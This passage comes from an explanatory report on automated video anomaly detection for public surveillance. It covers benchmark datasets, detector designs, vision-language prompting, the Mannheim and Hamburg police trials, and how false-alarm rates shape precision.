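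Wheelchair users counted as abnormal because the normal clips contained none. Nobody had to believe they were dangerous or know how often they used the path. If the researchers had included some wheelchair users in those clips and labelled the test footage to match, the same people would have counted as normal.

On frames showing a wheelchair user, the label wrongly rewards detectors that react to the wheelchair and penalises those that give the user the same low score as other pedestrians. There are so few cases that the effect on the overall AUC must be small.

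Developers could easily miss that the UCSD anomalies include wheelchairs, because two summaries of the dataset don't mention them. *Street Scene* lists the anomalies as "bike", "skater", "cart", "walk across" and "other", while ShanghaiTech University describes them all as vehicles, such as bicycles and cars. The *ADOC* website does mention a similar case, giving "person with a mobility scooter" as an example of a rare activity. That label is correct under a purely statistical definition, but an alert sent to a control room about the scooter would be an operational false positive.

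### Where in the picture

Jaywalking looks much like ordinary walking a few metres away. A detector can recognise it only if it has learned, from the same camera's footage, what usually happens at each spot in the picture. *Street Scene* gives the example of a restricted area. Footage from other cameras can't show that people never enter that area.

Whether an event is normal can depend on where in the scene it happens, as well as on the type of surface. Mumcu and colleagues, who argue that the field has neglected single scenes, separate dependence on context from dependence on location. A model may learn from context that cars belong on roads and people on pavements. But drivers may park along one part of a kerb and never along another, though both are road. People may also regularly cross the grass in one part of a scene and never walk on it elsewhere, so whether "person on grass" is normal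 depends only on the person's location.

Datasets with many cameras don't necessarily test this. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *NWPU Campus dataset* covers 43 scenes and includes events that are normal in one scene and abnormal in another. A model can classify those events correctly by identifying the camera, without distinguishing between places within the picture.

Convolutional networks, a common design, make the problem worse. They apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, so they respond to a shape in much the same way wherever it appears. Yang and Radke demonstrated this with a toy example in *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions*. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on pictures in which red squares appeared only in the upper left quarter and blue circles only in the bottom half. When they tested it on pictures with squares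 and circles anywhere, it reconstructed the misplaced shapes perfectly, so the reconstruction error did not reveal them.

### A detector with twelve regions

The nearest-example method in *Street Scene* handles location by keeping a separate collection for every patch, which requires a great many collections. In many places there is little to put in them. When Yang and Radke tried patches of 40 by 40 pixels, many didn't contain a single object in the training footage. Their own detector groups together the parts of the picture where similar things happen:

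1. It finds moving objects, classes each as a person, bicycle, car or motorcycle, and measures its speed and main direction.
2. For every pixel, it builds up a record of which classes passed over it, in which direction and how fast.
3. It clusters pixels with similar records into regions. On Street Scene the best number was 12, including traffic lanes, bike lanes and pavements.
4. For each region, it fits a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made of several overlapping bell curves, to the objects in the training footage.

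A new object, x, gets its score from the distribution p for the region it is in:

> anomaly score = −log p(x)

With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. A frame's score is the highest score of any object in it.

In one test clip, a person gets out of a parked car into the bike lane and then walks across the road. People often get out of cars this way on that street, so while the person is in the parking area or the bike lane, the anomaly score depends on how they move. It rises sharply as soon as they reach the traffic lanes, even though they are still just walking. Staff can also check a map of the regions and the objects typical of each, which is easier than checking the weights of an autoencoder. But the system has only four object classes, so a dog or a wheelchair has to go into whichever fits best.

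Yang and Radke report that their method has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.99 on Ped2 but only 0.67 on Street Scene, which is modestly better than guessing. According to Mumcu and colleagues, Ped1, Ped2 and Avenue contain very few anomalies that depend on location, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would work on a real street. A version of Yang and Radke's method that used a plain grid of 144 rectangles had a slightly higher AUC on Street Scene, 0.70, but was worse at marking the right part of the picture.

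AUC for whole frames doesn't measure whether the detector marked the right part of the frame. In one frame from *Street Scene*, somebody is opening a car boot at the top left, which counts as abnormal. The detector missed this and marked something harmless elsewhere, but the frame still counted as a correct detection.

### Rare on the bench

The best argument for one-class detectors is that, as Noghre and colleagues point out, no training set can contain every kind of anomaly, since some have never happened before. A detector that learns ordinary activity has a chance of detecting those. The approach also suits public cameras, most of which stay in one place and record the same scene for years. With enough footage, the software could learn that passengers on one platform queue by the stairs, or that cleaners cross a closed area at five in the morning, without anybody writing it down.

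Noghre and colleagues add that developers can't capture all normal behaviour either. The first school trip of the year may get a high anomaly score because the training footage didn't include one.

Familiar behaviour can also be harmful. Liu and colleagues suggest that a pickpocket walking away from a victim could be abnormal because of the motion, but a skilled pickpocket walks at the same speed as everyone else, and the network should predict that well. *Street Scene* describes the approach more modestly, as a way to find unusual footage for a person to inspect. That is reasonable if unusual footage is dangerous often enough to justify the inspection. The benchmarks can't show whether it is, because their labels record departures from normal activity, not whether anybody needed help.

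A more basic problem is that most of these detectors can't measure the twelve minutes our passenger has been sitting still on the bench. In the *Street Scene* method, a patch lasts four or seven frames, less than half a second. If the passenger doesn't move, every uᵢ in the distance formula is zero. An empty bench has no motion either, so every vᵢ is also zero, and so is the distance between the two. *Street Scene* reports that loitering was completely invisible to this version of the detector. A version that compared outlines against the background could detect the start of some cases, until the background model absorbed the motionless person. A next-frame predictor has the same problem, because a person sitting still is very easy to predict.

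A developer could add the length of the wait to each description. The score would then depend on when the camera recorded the normal footage, since a wait that is unusual on a weekday morning may be normal late on a Sunday. Zhu and colleagues note that, even for one camera, anomalies can differ between day and night and between workdays and weekends. The developer might therefore need several models or a way to include the timetable.

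Even a perfect measure of rarity would be no better than the ten-minute rule at telling apart the four people who might be on the bench. It could also miss people at the stations where they most need help. If a homeless person sits on the bench every night during the training period, the model learns that this is normal and raises no alert when another person does the same. At a station where nobody has done it before, the same behaviour gets a high score.

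A one-class detector also has a threshold, perhaps 0.2 on the cosine scale, but a passenger can't check it with a watch the way they could check a time limit. The homelessness charity that wanted to know why the limit wasn't twenty minutes would instead have to ask which weeks of footage the supplier had used and who was sitting on the bench in it.

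## Learning violence and crime from labelled clips

Developers who want alerts for assaults rather than for anything unfamiliar can train a detector on footage of assaults. Such footage is scarce, and labelling it is slow if somebody has to mark where each event begins and ends. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, avoided most of this labelling by using weak supervision, which required only one label per training video, normal or abnormal.

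### Training on pairs of videos

The method cuts every video into 32 segments of equal length. The videos average about four minutes, so a typical segment lasts seven or eight seconds, but in an hour-long video it lasts nearly two minutes. An existing network converts each 16-frame piece of video into 4,096 numbers, and the software averages these over the segment. A brief punch therefore has less effect on the average in a long video than in a short one. A smaller network then turns each segment's average into an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

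In the jargon, each video is a "bag" of segments. At least one segment in an abnormal bag contains the event, and no segment in a normal bag does. Training compares one bag of each kind, using only the highest-scoring segment from each:

> ranking loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video)

The loss falls as the two scores move apart, and it reaches zero when the abnormal video's highest score is 1 and the normal video's is 0. Sultani and colleagues add two terms that apply only to the abnormal video, whose scores are s₁ to s₃₂:

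> loss = ranking loss + λ₁ × the sum of (sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁)² + λ₂ × the sum of sᵢ

The λ₁ (smoothness) term penalises sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, because video is continuous and scores should change gradually. The λ₂ (sparsity) term penalises high scores in general, because the event usually takes up only a small part of the video. Both weights are 0.00008.

Here is an invented example with four segments instead of 32.

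| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with a fight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Normal video | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ranking loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4, or 0.6. The squared jumps in the fight video add up to 0.62, and its scores add up to 1.4. After weighting, these two extra terms add only about 0.00016 to the loss. This training step will mainly raise the 0.8 and lower the 0.4.

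The label doesn't specify that the fight is in segment 3. Suppose it is in segment 2, and segment 3 shows a crowd running up to watch. The network then learns from this pair that running crowds are abnormal. Other pairs can correct this only if some normal videos also contain running crowds. Detecting anything that is common in the abnormal videos and rare in the normal ones can reduce the loss as effectively as detecting violence. The detector raised false alarms when people suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

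The method reached an AUC of 0.754 on the researchers' own dataset, UCF-Crime, and 0.744 without the two extra terms. The autoencoder of Hasan and colleagues, which was trained only on the normal videos, scored 0.506, barely better than guessing. It tended to give high anomaly scores to normal activity that was absent from its training videos. At a threshold of 0.5, its false-alarm rate on normal test videos was 27.2%, compared with 1.9% for the new method.

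Later detectors, some built on vision-language models, have achieved AUCs far above 0.754 on UCF-Crime. A higher AUC means only that a detector agrees more closely with the dataset's labels.

### Thirteen searches on YouTube

Ten annotators collected the dataset by searching YouTube and LiveLeak, a video site known for graphic footage. They searched for 13 kinds of event, with variations such as "car crash" and "road accident", and used Google Translate to repeat the searches in French, Russian, Chinese and other languages. They threw out edited videos, pranks, news reports, compilations, handheld footage and videos in which the anomaly wasn't clear. This left 950 abnormal videos, and they added 950 normal ones that met the same conditions.

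| Event | Videos of each |
|---|---|
| Road accident, robbery | 150 |
| Burglary, stealing | 100 |
| Abuse, arrest, arson, assault, explosion, fighting, shooting, shoplifting, vandalism | 50 |

Sultani and colleagues chose these events for their effect on public safety. Assault and fighting together make up 100 of the 950 abnormal videos, fewer than road accidents. One of the abuse videos shows somebody beating a dog. The list also includes arrests, so a detector that gives a high score to police officers restraining somebody is correct by the dataset's definition. In a police control room, that alert would often be about officers the operator had just sent.

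The ranking loss treats all 13 events alike, so an operator can't tell from a high score whether to expect a fight, a fire or a shoplifter. Naming the event was much harder for the networks of 2018. In a separate experiment, the better of two networks chose the right category for 28.4% of videos, compared with about 8% for guessing.

A video could enter the abnormal half only if a camera recorded the event, somebody uploaded it with words that matched a search, and an annotator found it clear. A shove between friends or an argument that ends without a blow is unlikely to meet all three conditions. Operators have to judge such cases all the time, but the test videos largely leave them out, so detectors probably perform better on these videos than they would on a street. The paper describes abnormal behaviour as subjective and hard to define. For the test videos, several annotators marked when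 each event began and ended, and the researchers averaged the times. If one annotator marked the start of an assault at the first shout and another at the first punch, the official start would fall between the two.

The paper gives no search terms for the normal videos. If those videos tended to come from quieter places or different kinds of camera, a detector could improve its score by learning those differences instead of anything about crime.

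### Films and five-second fights

*XD-Violence* (2020) is a larger dataset, with 4,754 videos from films and online sources, according to Zhu and colleagues. It covers six kinds of event and includes sound, which improved detection. UCF-Crime's annotators rejected edited footage and pranks, but the film clips in XD-Violence are both edited and acted. Directors use close-ups, cuts and sound effects so that the audience recognises a fight, whereas a camera above a station platform has one distant view and often no microphone.

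Other datasets cover only fighting. RWF-2000, one of the best known, has 2,000 five-second clips of surveillance footage from YouTube, half of them labelled violent. In a clip that short, a label for the whole clip is fairly precise, so developers can train an ordinary classifier without a ranking loss.

A classifier's definition of violence depends as much on the non-violent clips as on the violent ones. If the non-violent clips mostly show people walking and talking, the classifier can separate the two groups by fast movement and how close together people are, and it will then label dancing as violence. It has to learn a finer distinction only if the non-violent clips also show people dancing, hugging and playing.

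### Fighting as a moving skeleton

The detectors described so far work from pixels. A pose-based detector first finds each person and estimates the positions of joints such as shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips and knees. These keypoints form a stick figure. A common scheme has 17 keypoints, each with a horizontal and vertical position, so two seconds of one person at 25 frames per second gives 1,700 numbers (17 × 2 × 50). A classifier trained on labelled sequences then assigns the movement to a class such as hitting, kicking or falling.

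In a typical punch, one wrist moves quickly away from its own shoulder and towards another person's head or body. In a kick, an ankle moves similarly. In a fall, the head and hips drop towards the height of the ankles, and the body ends up roughly horizontal. Developers don't usually write these patterns down as rules, but a network can learn such patterns from the coordinates.

Stick figures leave out clothing, skin colour and background, which should give a network fewer accidental clues to pick up. They also leave out useful evidence, and Noghre and colleagues note that a weapon is harder to detect once the picture is reduced to a set of joints.

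Hugging and strangling look similar as stick figures. In both, one person's hands may be near the other's neck, the bodies are close together, and each hides some of the other's joints, so the software has to estimate where those joints are. Keypoints that stop at the wrist don't show whether fingers are closing round a throat, and they don't show pressure, facial expression or consent. A child kicking a football makes much the same leg movement as somebody kicking a person, and the ball isn't part of the skeleton. If another child is standing behind the ball, the foot may appear to reach them in the flat picture.

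Play-fighting is harder still, because the players are imitating the movements of a fight. People watching can often tell it from a real fight by the laughter, or by what the players do next. Software could also wait to see whether two people walk away together, but in a real assault waiting would delay the alert.

### Mannheim

Police in Mannheim, a city in south-west Germany, began testing a pose-based system on public cameras in December 2018. Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute in Karlsruhe, develops the software. When it detects a suspicious movement, an alarm sounds in the police control room and a window beside the live picture shows the scene with a yellow box round it. An officer then decides what to do.

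Real assaults were too rare to provide enough training footage, so police officers acted them out. They filmed 136 scripted scenes in 2020, according to the state interior ministry's answer in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). By August 2026 they had made 2,000 and were planning 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (Kurz, 2026), a critical commentary. Kurz doubts that officers can reproduce the dynamics of a real brawl. Officers who take care not to hurt each other are also play-fighting, so the network learns violence partly from behaviour it should ignore. Training has also included real footage and, more recently, 3D models.

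Accounts of what the software is meant to recognise differ. *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (Schwarzbeck, 2025) reports a long list from the police. It begins with blows, kicks, shoves, barging and strangleholds, and also includes aggressive or defensive postures, staggering, running, dancing, sitting, carrying things and hugging. The police said the software has to recognise normal situations to tell them apart from relevant ones.

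Markus Müller, who leads the project at Fraunhofer, gave a shorter list to a committee of Berlin's state parliament in June 2026. According to the transcript, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026), he said his team trains the network only on kicking, hitting and strangling. He also doubted that anybody could define "atypical" movement. Both lists could be accurate if the software recognises many movements but raises alerts for only a few. Two months later, Kurz asked the police about the system's 17 defined activity patterns, but they did not disclose them.

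State law limits automatic analysis to patterns of behaviour that suggest a crime. The ministry concluded in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025) that this excludes a person lying helpless on the ground, although the existing cameras could record one. For the same reason, an alert for an ordinary hug is a technical false positive. Müller defended such alerts in an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, arguing that a hug from a stranger may be unwelcome and that an officer should check. Some hugs are unwelcome, but his argument changes the target of detection from strangling to unwanted contact, and a stick figure can't show whether contact is unwanted.

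### Very reliable, but not measured

Müller told AlgorithmWatch that officers at first switched the software off because it flagged so many movements. In December 2023, the interior ministry told the state parliament that the results were "very reliable and robust". It also said that the software wasn't ready for the market. The police used its alerts only to develop it further and didn't log them in a standard way, according to the ministry. The ministry therefore had no detailed count of alerts that turned out to be relevant to the police, and no experience of the software in live operation.

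In the first ten months of 2023, officers watching the cameras in the usual way noticed 552 relevant incidents. Patrols responded immediately to 334 of them, and 185 of those involved a suspected crime. Not all of these were assaults, and the software wasn't running on every camera. But the police could have checked how many of the assaults recorded by connected cameras had raised an alert, which would have given a rough figure for recall, at least for incidents that officers noticed.

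The only public error figure from Mannheim is vague. Kurz quotes an older police remark about improving a daily error rate that was still in the "lower double-digit range". She takes this to mean that perhaps 10% or 20% of the results were false alarms, though it could also mean ten or twenty false alarms a day. The police didn't answer her question about how many alerts the software raised in 2025. As of August 2026, no precision, recall or false-positive rate from the project was public.

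The ministry attributed the slow progress to the work of preparing video for training and to the pandemic. It extended the project from five years to eight, until November 2026, and promised an evaluation involving scientists at the start of 2027.

### 1,400 alerts in Hamburg

Hamburg borrowed the software for a pilot that started in July 2023, with three months of planning and three months of testing. The police connected it to four existing cameras on the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, without retraining it on local footage. The launch statement, reprinted by Euro Security, listed hitting, kicking, pushing and the formation of groups of onlookers. A group of onlookers is only a proxy for violence, since people gather round street musicians as well as fights.

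Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the Berlin hearing that the test produced 1,400 alerts, of which 11 were relevant to the police. Another witness, Philipp Knopp of Chemnitz University of Technology, who had studied the trial, also reported 11 relevant incidents, along with one suspected offence and more than 1,000 alerts that had no relevance to criminal law. He added that the Hamburg police, who collected the numbers, didn't consider them especially valid.

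By Marx's figures, 0.8% of alerts were useful. If the test lasted 90 days, officers received about 16 alerts a day and found something relevant about once every eight days. Neither witness said how many assaults the software missed.

Hamburg's interior ministry was much more positive. After the test, its spokesperson said the added value of early detection and rapid intervention could be considered "a given", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, which is based on a news agency report. The two assessments don't quite contradict each other, because 11 useful alerts may be worth having if officers can dismiss each of the rest in a few seconds. But the ministry would also need to know how many of the 11 incidents officers would have noticed anyway.

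Police officers told Knopp's team that the alerts included hugs, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying down. Interviewees also mentioned people dangling their legs while sitting. An alert for a kicked football is an operational false positive if the software is meant to detect all kicks, because it has worked correctly, and a technical one if it is meant to detect only kicks aimed at people.

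The officers in Hamburg had to make a similar distinction when they marked each alert as relevant to the police, technically relevant or completely irrelevant. To decide whether an alert was technically relevant, they had to imagine what the software should have reacted to. Knopp recommended defining all three categories before the next evaluation.

### The position in 2026

Hamburg changed its law and started a longer trial on 1 September 2025, this time with permission to use footage of the public for training. In Mannheim, 59 of the 72 cameras were connected to the software by August 2026, up from 40 in February 2025. The police there have tested a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software detects something. If officers relied on it alone, they would no longer happen to notice incidents the software missed.

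Officers' decisions are also becoming training labels. The Mannheim software already learns from alerts that officers confirm. Berlin has hired the company adesso to supply a system for high-crime places, and police there expect to train it on alerts that officers have marked as worth a response or not. This gives developers real footage instead of acted fights, but it changes what the label means. An officer may dismiss a genuine scuffle because it is already over, or send a patrol to a harmless group because of previous trouble there. The software would then learn which scenes police respond to, and it would get no labels for assaults that never raised an alert.

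Marx told the Berlin committee that, according to press reports, the city wanted three out of four alerts to be genuine. In the Hamburg test, fewer than one in a hundred had been relevant. The software has had more training since then, and German officials expect it to keep improving, but there are no public figures on its improvement.

Meanwhile, more trials are starting. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist* that Baden-Württemberg's governing parties want to combine behaviour detection with facial recognition in Mannheim and two other cities. Hamburg's underground operator is testing behaviour detection in its stations and plans to add Landungsbrücken, by the harbour, in early 2027. Kurz (2026) found hardly any reliable figures for that project either in *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras*.

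## Describing abnormality in words to a vision-language model

A developer who has no footage of assaults can instead describe an assault to a vision-language model. These models have already learned from huge collections of images and text, so they can often respond to a description without any training on surveillance video. The developer sends the model some frames and a written prompt and gets back a caption, a yes or no, or a number. The prompt largely replaces the zones, normal footage or labelled clips that define abnormality in other detectors. The definition also depends on the choice of model, the number of frames and how the developer turns the model's answer into an anomaly score.

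### A caption, a summary and a rating

Zanella, Menapace and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*, built a detector called LAVAD entirely from existing models. It works in five steps:

1. A captioning model describes each frame in a sentence.
2. Many captions are wrong, so the software compares each frame with all the captions from the video and keeps the one that fits best.
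3. A language model, which never receives the pictures, summarises ten captions spread over ten seconds.
4. The language model rates the summary. The prompt begins "If you were a law enforcement agency, how would you rate the scene", and sets 0 as a standard scene and 1 as one with suspicious activities. The model has to pick one of eleven values from 0 to 1.
5. The software replaces each rating with a weighted average of the ratings whose summaries best match that piece of video.

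LAVAD reached an AUC of 0.803 on UCF-Crime, the dataset of crime videos from YouTube and LiveLeak. When the language model rated captions of single frames, without the other steps, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.64.

The language model can't recover details missing from the captions or check whether the captions are accurate. In one example from the supplement to *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), a man was behaving suspiciously near a car, but the summary described him stealing it, which caused a false alarm. Captions also described "a person riding a skateboard down a road" when the road was empty.

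LAVAD needs no training, but its developers adjusted the prompt's wording to suit each dataset. For XD-Violence, which includes film clips, they dropped the police role and changed "suspicious" to "suspicious or potentially criminal". The police role had lowered average precision (precision averaged over thresholds) from 0.603 to 0.588, while the extra words raised it to 0.620.

Later training-free methods mostly change how they divide the video. *EventVAD* (2025) splits it into separate events before a model judges them, and *VADTree* arranges longer and shorter segments in a tree. Both still rely on what the model already treats as abnormal.

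### Five learned questions

*VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) trains the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. One copy of a vision-language model receives eight frames from a video and a list of questions, and classifies the video as normal or abnormal. A second copy receives the frames, the classifications and the correct labels for two videos at a time, and rewrites the questions. After many rounds, the software keeps the list that gave the best accuracy on validation videos.

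Training began with one handwritten question about suspicious people or unusual objects and ended with five. Three are about whether people, vehicles or objects are out of their typical positions or departing from their usual behaviour or function. The fourth is about damage or unusual movement, and the fifth is about unusual sounds, although the model receives only silent frames. A ten-second clip also doesn't show how anyone in it usually behaves, so the model can only answer from what it learned about other people in other places.

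| Prompt, using the same model | AUC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|
| "Describe the video and is there any anomaly?" | 0.531 |
| "Are there any abnormal events in the video?" | 0.650 |
| VERA with no guiding questions | 0.788 |
| VERA with the handwritten question | 0.812 |
| VERA with the learned questions | 0.866 |

The words account for only part of this improvement. With the learned questions but no further processing, the AUC was 0.761. The rest came from averaging similar segments, smoothing the scores over time and giving more weight to the middle of each video. The extra weight presumably helps because events in the test videos tend to happen near the middle. Footage from a live camera has no middle, so this weighting could not be applied to it.

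The questions also work best with the model that learned them. When Ye and colleagues gave the small model questions learned by a larger version of the same model, its AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.804. A supplier that updates its model can therefore change what the system flags, even if the prompt stays the same.

### From crime videos to one street

Mumcu and colleagues tested four of these detectors on Street Scene, the dataset filmed above a single road. The UCF-Crime figures and both figures for detectors that learn from one scene come from the original papers.

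| Detector | Trained on | UCF-Crime AUC | Street Scene AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | No anomaly footage | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | No anomaly footage | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | No anomaly footage | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Labelled videos | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal footage of the street | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal footage of the street | – | 0.67 |

The three training-free methods did little or no better than guessing on Street Scene. The models they use were trained on many examples of fights and burglaries, but whether a parked car is abnormal on this street depends on where it is. At a boxing match, a model that recognises fighting will react to the fight in the ring as well as to one in the audience, so an operator needs to know which caused the alert. Only five of the 46 recent papers that Mumcu and colleagues reviewed measured whether the detector marked the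 right place.

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models. A police officer asked to rate suspicious activity would probably give jaywalking a low score too, and Mumcu and colleagues don't report adding Street Scene's written conditions to the prompts. Some of the gap may therefore come from prompts that asked the wrong question. The same team developed MLLM-EVAD, and one team member helped to create Street Scene. But MLLM-EVAD itself uses a language model's descriptions of activity, so its result suggests that language models can do better when given normal footage of the scene.

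The UCF-Crime scores may also be too high. Developers of large models often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't rule out that a model was trained on some of the test videos.

### Why VERA scored zero

VERA classified every frame of Street Scene as normal, even though its training had included all the abnormal test videos. An AUC of 0.00 looks much worse than guessing, but here it follows from how the researchers treated ties. The usual definition gives a tie half credit:

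> AUC = chance that the abnormal frame scores higher + ½ × chance of a tie

If every frame has the same score, every comparison between a normal and an abnormal frame is a tie, and the AUC is 0.5. Mumcu and colleagues instead drew a curve on which VERA detected nothing until the false-positive rate reached 1, which gives an AUC of 0. This is equivalent to ranking every normal frame as more abnormal than every abnormal one. The opposite ranking would have given an AUC of 1 from the same output. An operator on that street would have received no alerts, correct or false.

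Less extreme ties are common whenever a developer uses a model's answer as the anomaly score. Before a model outputs "Yes" or "No", it calculates a probability for each. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.56 for one clip and 0.94 for another, both answers are "Yes" and both clips get a score of 1. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* measures how much this matters by comparing the plain answer with a weighted score:

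> anomaly score = the sum over all possible answers of (value of the answer × its probability)

With yes or no, this is simply the probability of "Yes". The study used four open models of similar size on two video datasets and two sets of product photographs, with seven answer scales. Within each comparison, the model, pictures, prompt and probabilities were identical. The weighted score did better in all 112 comparisons. These are some of the average AUCs on UCF-Crime:

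| Permitted answers | Plain answer | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.787 | 0.844 |
| 0.0 to 9.0, in steps of 0.1 | 0.797 | 0.842 |

A finer rating scale helps, but the models used only about 13 or 14 of the 91 ratings on the finest one. Most of the difference between using plain answers and using probabilities comes from ties, where several clips get the same answer. Using the probabilities only to break these ties recovered at least 95% of the average gap on every dataset.

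The loss is greatest when false alarms have to be rare. With a false-positive rate of at most 1%, plain answers detected 1% of the abnormal frames in UCF-Crime, and weighted scores detected 16.5%. A yes-or-no answer also fixes the threshold at a probability of 0.5, so an operator who gets too many alerts can adjust only the wording of the prompt.

Developers need access to the probabilities to use this remedy. They were available in the study because its models were open, but a commercial service may return only text. A developer could ask the same question many times and count the "Yes" answers, but even with 256 repetitions, this method performed worse than the weighted score on every dataset.

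This simple change compares well with much more elaborate systems. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) lists an average precision of 0.685 for QVAD, in which an agent questions a small vision model, and 0.702 for PANDA, which adds retrieval and other tools. A single yes-or-no question with weighted scores averaged 0.690 on XD-Violence. The underlying models differ, so the scores don't show which design is better.

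### When wording matters

Small changes in wording may make little difference. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* also tested one model with four versions of its video prompt, including one that asked whether anything "unusual or dangerous" was happening. The weighted AUC on UCF-Crime stayed between 0.853 and 0.860.

Naming the events can make a huge difference. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, clips lasting one to three seconds. They tried 13 prompts, each with and without the dataset's own list of anomalies. For the best one on ShanghaiTech, with three-second clips, the list had this effect:

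| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General definition of an anomaly | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| The same prompt plus the list | 81.2% | 53.3% | 0.64 |

Precision and recall here measure agreement with the dataset's labels. Without the list, the model classified almost everything as normal. Longer definitions didn't reliably help, and one long prompt reached an F1 of only 0.16 even with the list. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model was limited more by a lack of guidance than by poor visual perception. But the list also gave the model the dataset's definition of abnormal, and any such list, like the French decree, covers only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

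A detector's scores can also depend very little on the definition it is given. Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether scores change when the prompt specifies an explosion instead of a shooting. LaGoVAD, a detector designed to follow written definitions, gave nearly the same scores for both. In an existing test with changing definitions on XD-Violence, it had an AUC of 0.859, while a part of it that never received the definition had an AUC of 0.847. Most frames in that test were normal, so a detector could get a high AUC by separating any kind of trouble from ordinary activity.

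Song and Lee therefore removed the normal frames and measured how well each detector separated the named event from other abnormal events. Across three datasets, LaGoVAD's AUC was between 0.41 and 0.49, no better than guessing. InternVL3, a general vision-language model, reached 0.65 to 0.71. Their method, DeCoS, reached 0.76 to 0.87. It subtracts the average evidence for the competing definitions, so that general signs of abnormality cancel out. In 43 real videos with more than one kind of event, giving the general models the right definition instead of a wrong one made almost no difference or made them slightly worse.

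### Suspicious, in danger or in need of help

Suppose that staff want a model to watch the platform bench. They could ask whether the passenger is suspicious, in danger or in need of help. Somebody who knew each passenger's situation might answer like this:

| Passenger | Suspicious | In danger | In need of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a friend | No | No | No |
| Ill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homeless | No | Perhaps | Yes |
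| Thinking of suicide | No | Yes | Yes |

If all four people look identical, the model has to give the same answer for each. If the model is asked whether they are "suspicious", the correct answer is no for all four, so even a perfect system would send nobody to the three who need help. If it is asked whether they are "in need of help", yes is correct for three of them, and the fourth is asked a harmless question by a member of staff. LAVAD's police prompt has no obvious place for an ill passenger, because its scale runs only from a standard scene to a suspicious one.

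None of the three questions gives the model the twelve minutes of context it lacks. LAVAD and VERA assess about ten seconds of video at a time, and Yao and colleagues used even shorter clips. A developer could use a tracker to time the passenger and add the result to the prompt, but would still have to specify how long is too long, as TfL did with its ten-minute rule.

### Rules for one platform

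Words have an important advantage over weeks of footage because staff can write down what they know about a place. A prompt could state that passengers often wait half an hour on Sundays and that cleaners cross the closed area at five in the morning. Nobody would have to retrain the model, and outsiders could challenge the instructions if they were published, as they can a written rule. Mumcu and colleagues accept that general models can work well for common events such as fights, burglaries and falls.

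According to *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025), AnomalyRuler derives rules from a few example videos and gives them to a language model to apply, so staff might not have to write every rule themselves. Staff could correct a bad rule before it caused an alert, but given what Song and Lee found, they would still need to test whether the model followed the correction.

Many of these systems also explain their scores. VERA prompts its model for a one-sentence explanation, which can help an operator find the cause of an alert. But a convincing explanation can be false, as LAVAD's summary of a car theft that never happened would have been. Explanations can also reduce accuracy. Across eight video tests in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, requesting a description before the answer lowered the weighted results by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

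Some of VERA's explanations may arrive late. In one of its example videos, a man tries to steal money from washing machines in a laundromat and the police arrest him. The anomaly score rises gradually and approaches 1 during the arrest, when the police are already there.

Newer methods are designed to use more of the scene. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that combines images with sound and adapts its questions to the video, which the paper calls reasoning in a "scene-aware way". The method has no training stage in which to learn what usually happens at a particular camera. It took 1.69 seconds to process each frame, compared with 2.03 for LAVAD, so on the same hardware it would fall behind a live camera even at one frame per second.

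These results come from recorded videos. The trials in Paris, Willesden Green and Hamburg used older kinds of software, so they don't show how a vision-language model would perform on a public camera.

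## From score to alarm: thresholds, rare events and human response

Suppose a city runs a detector on 300 cameras for 20 hours a day, and the software decides once a minute, for each camera, whether to raise an alert. That makes 360,000 decisions a day (300 × 60 × 20). Five real events happen each day, each within a single minute. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented and generous to the detector. The best vision-language scores in the last section gave a recall of only 16.5% on the abnormal frames in UCF-Crime, at a false-positive rate of up to 1%.

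On an average day, the detector finds 4.5 of the five events. It also raises a false alert for 0.1% of the 359,995 uneventful minutes, or about 360 times:

> precision = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 360) = 1.2%

The control room gets an alert about every three minutes and twenty seconds, and one in 81 is real. For any recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the formula is:

> precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

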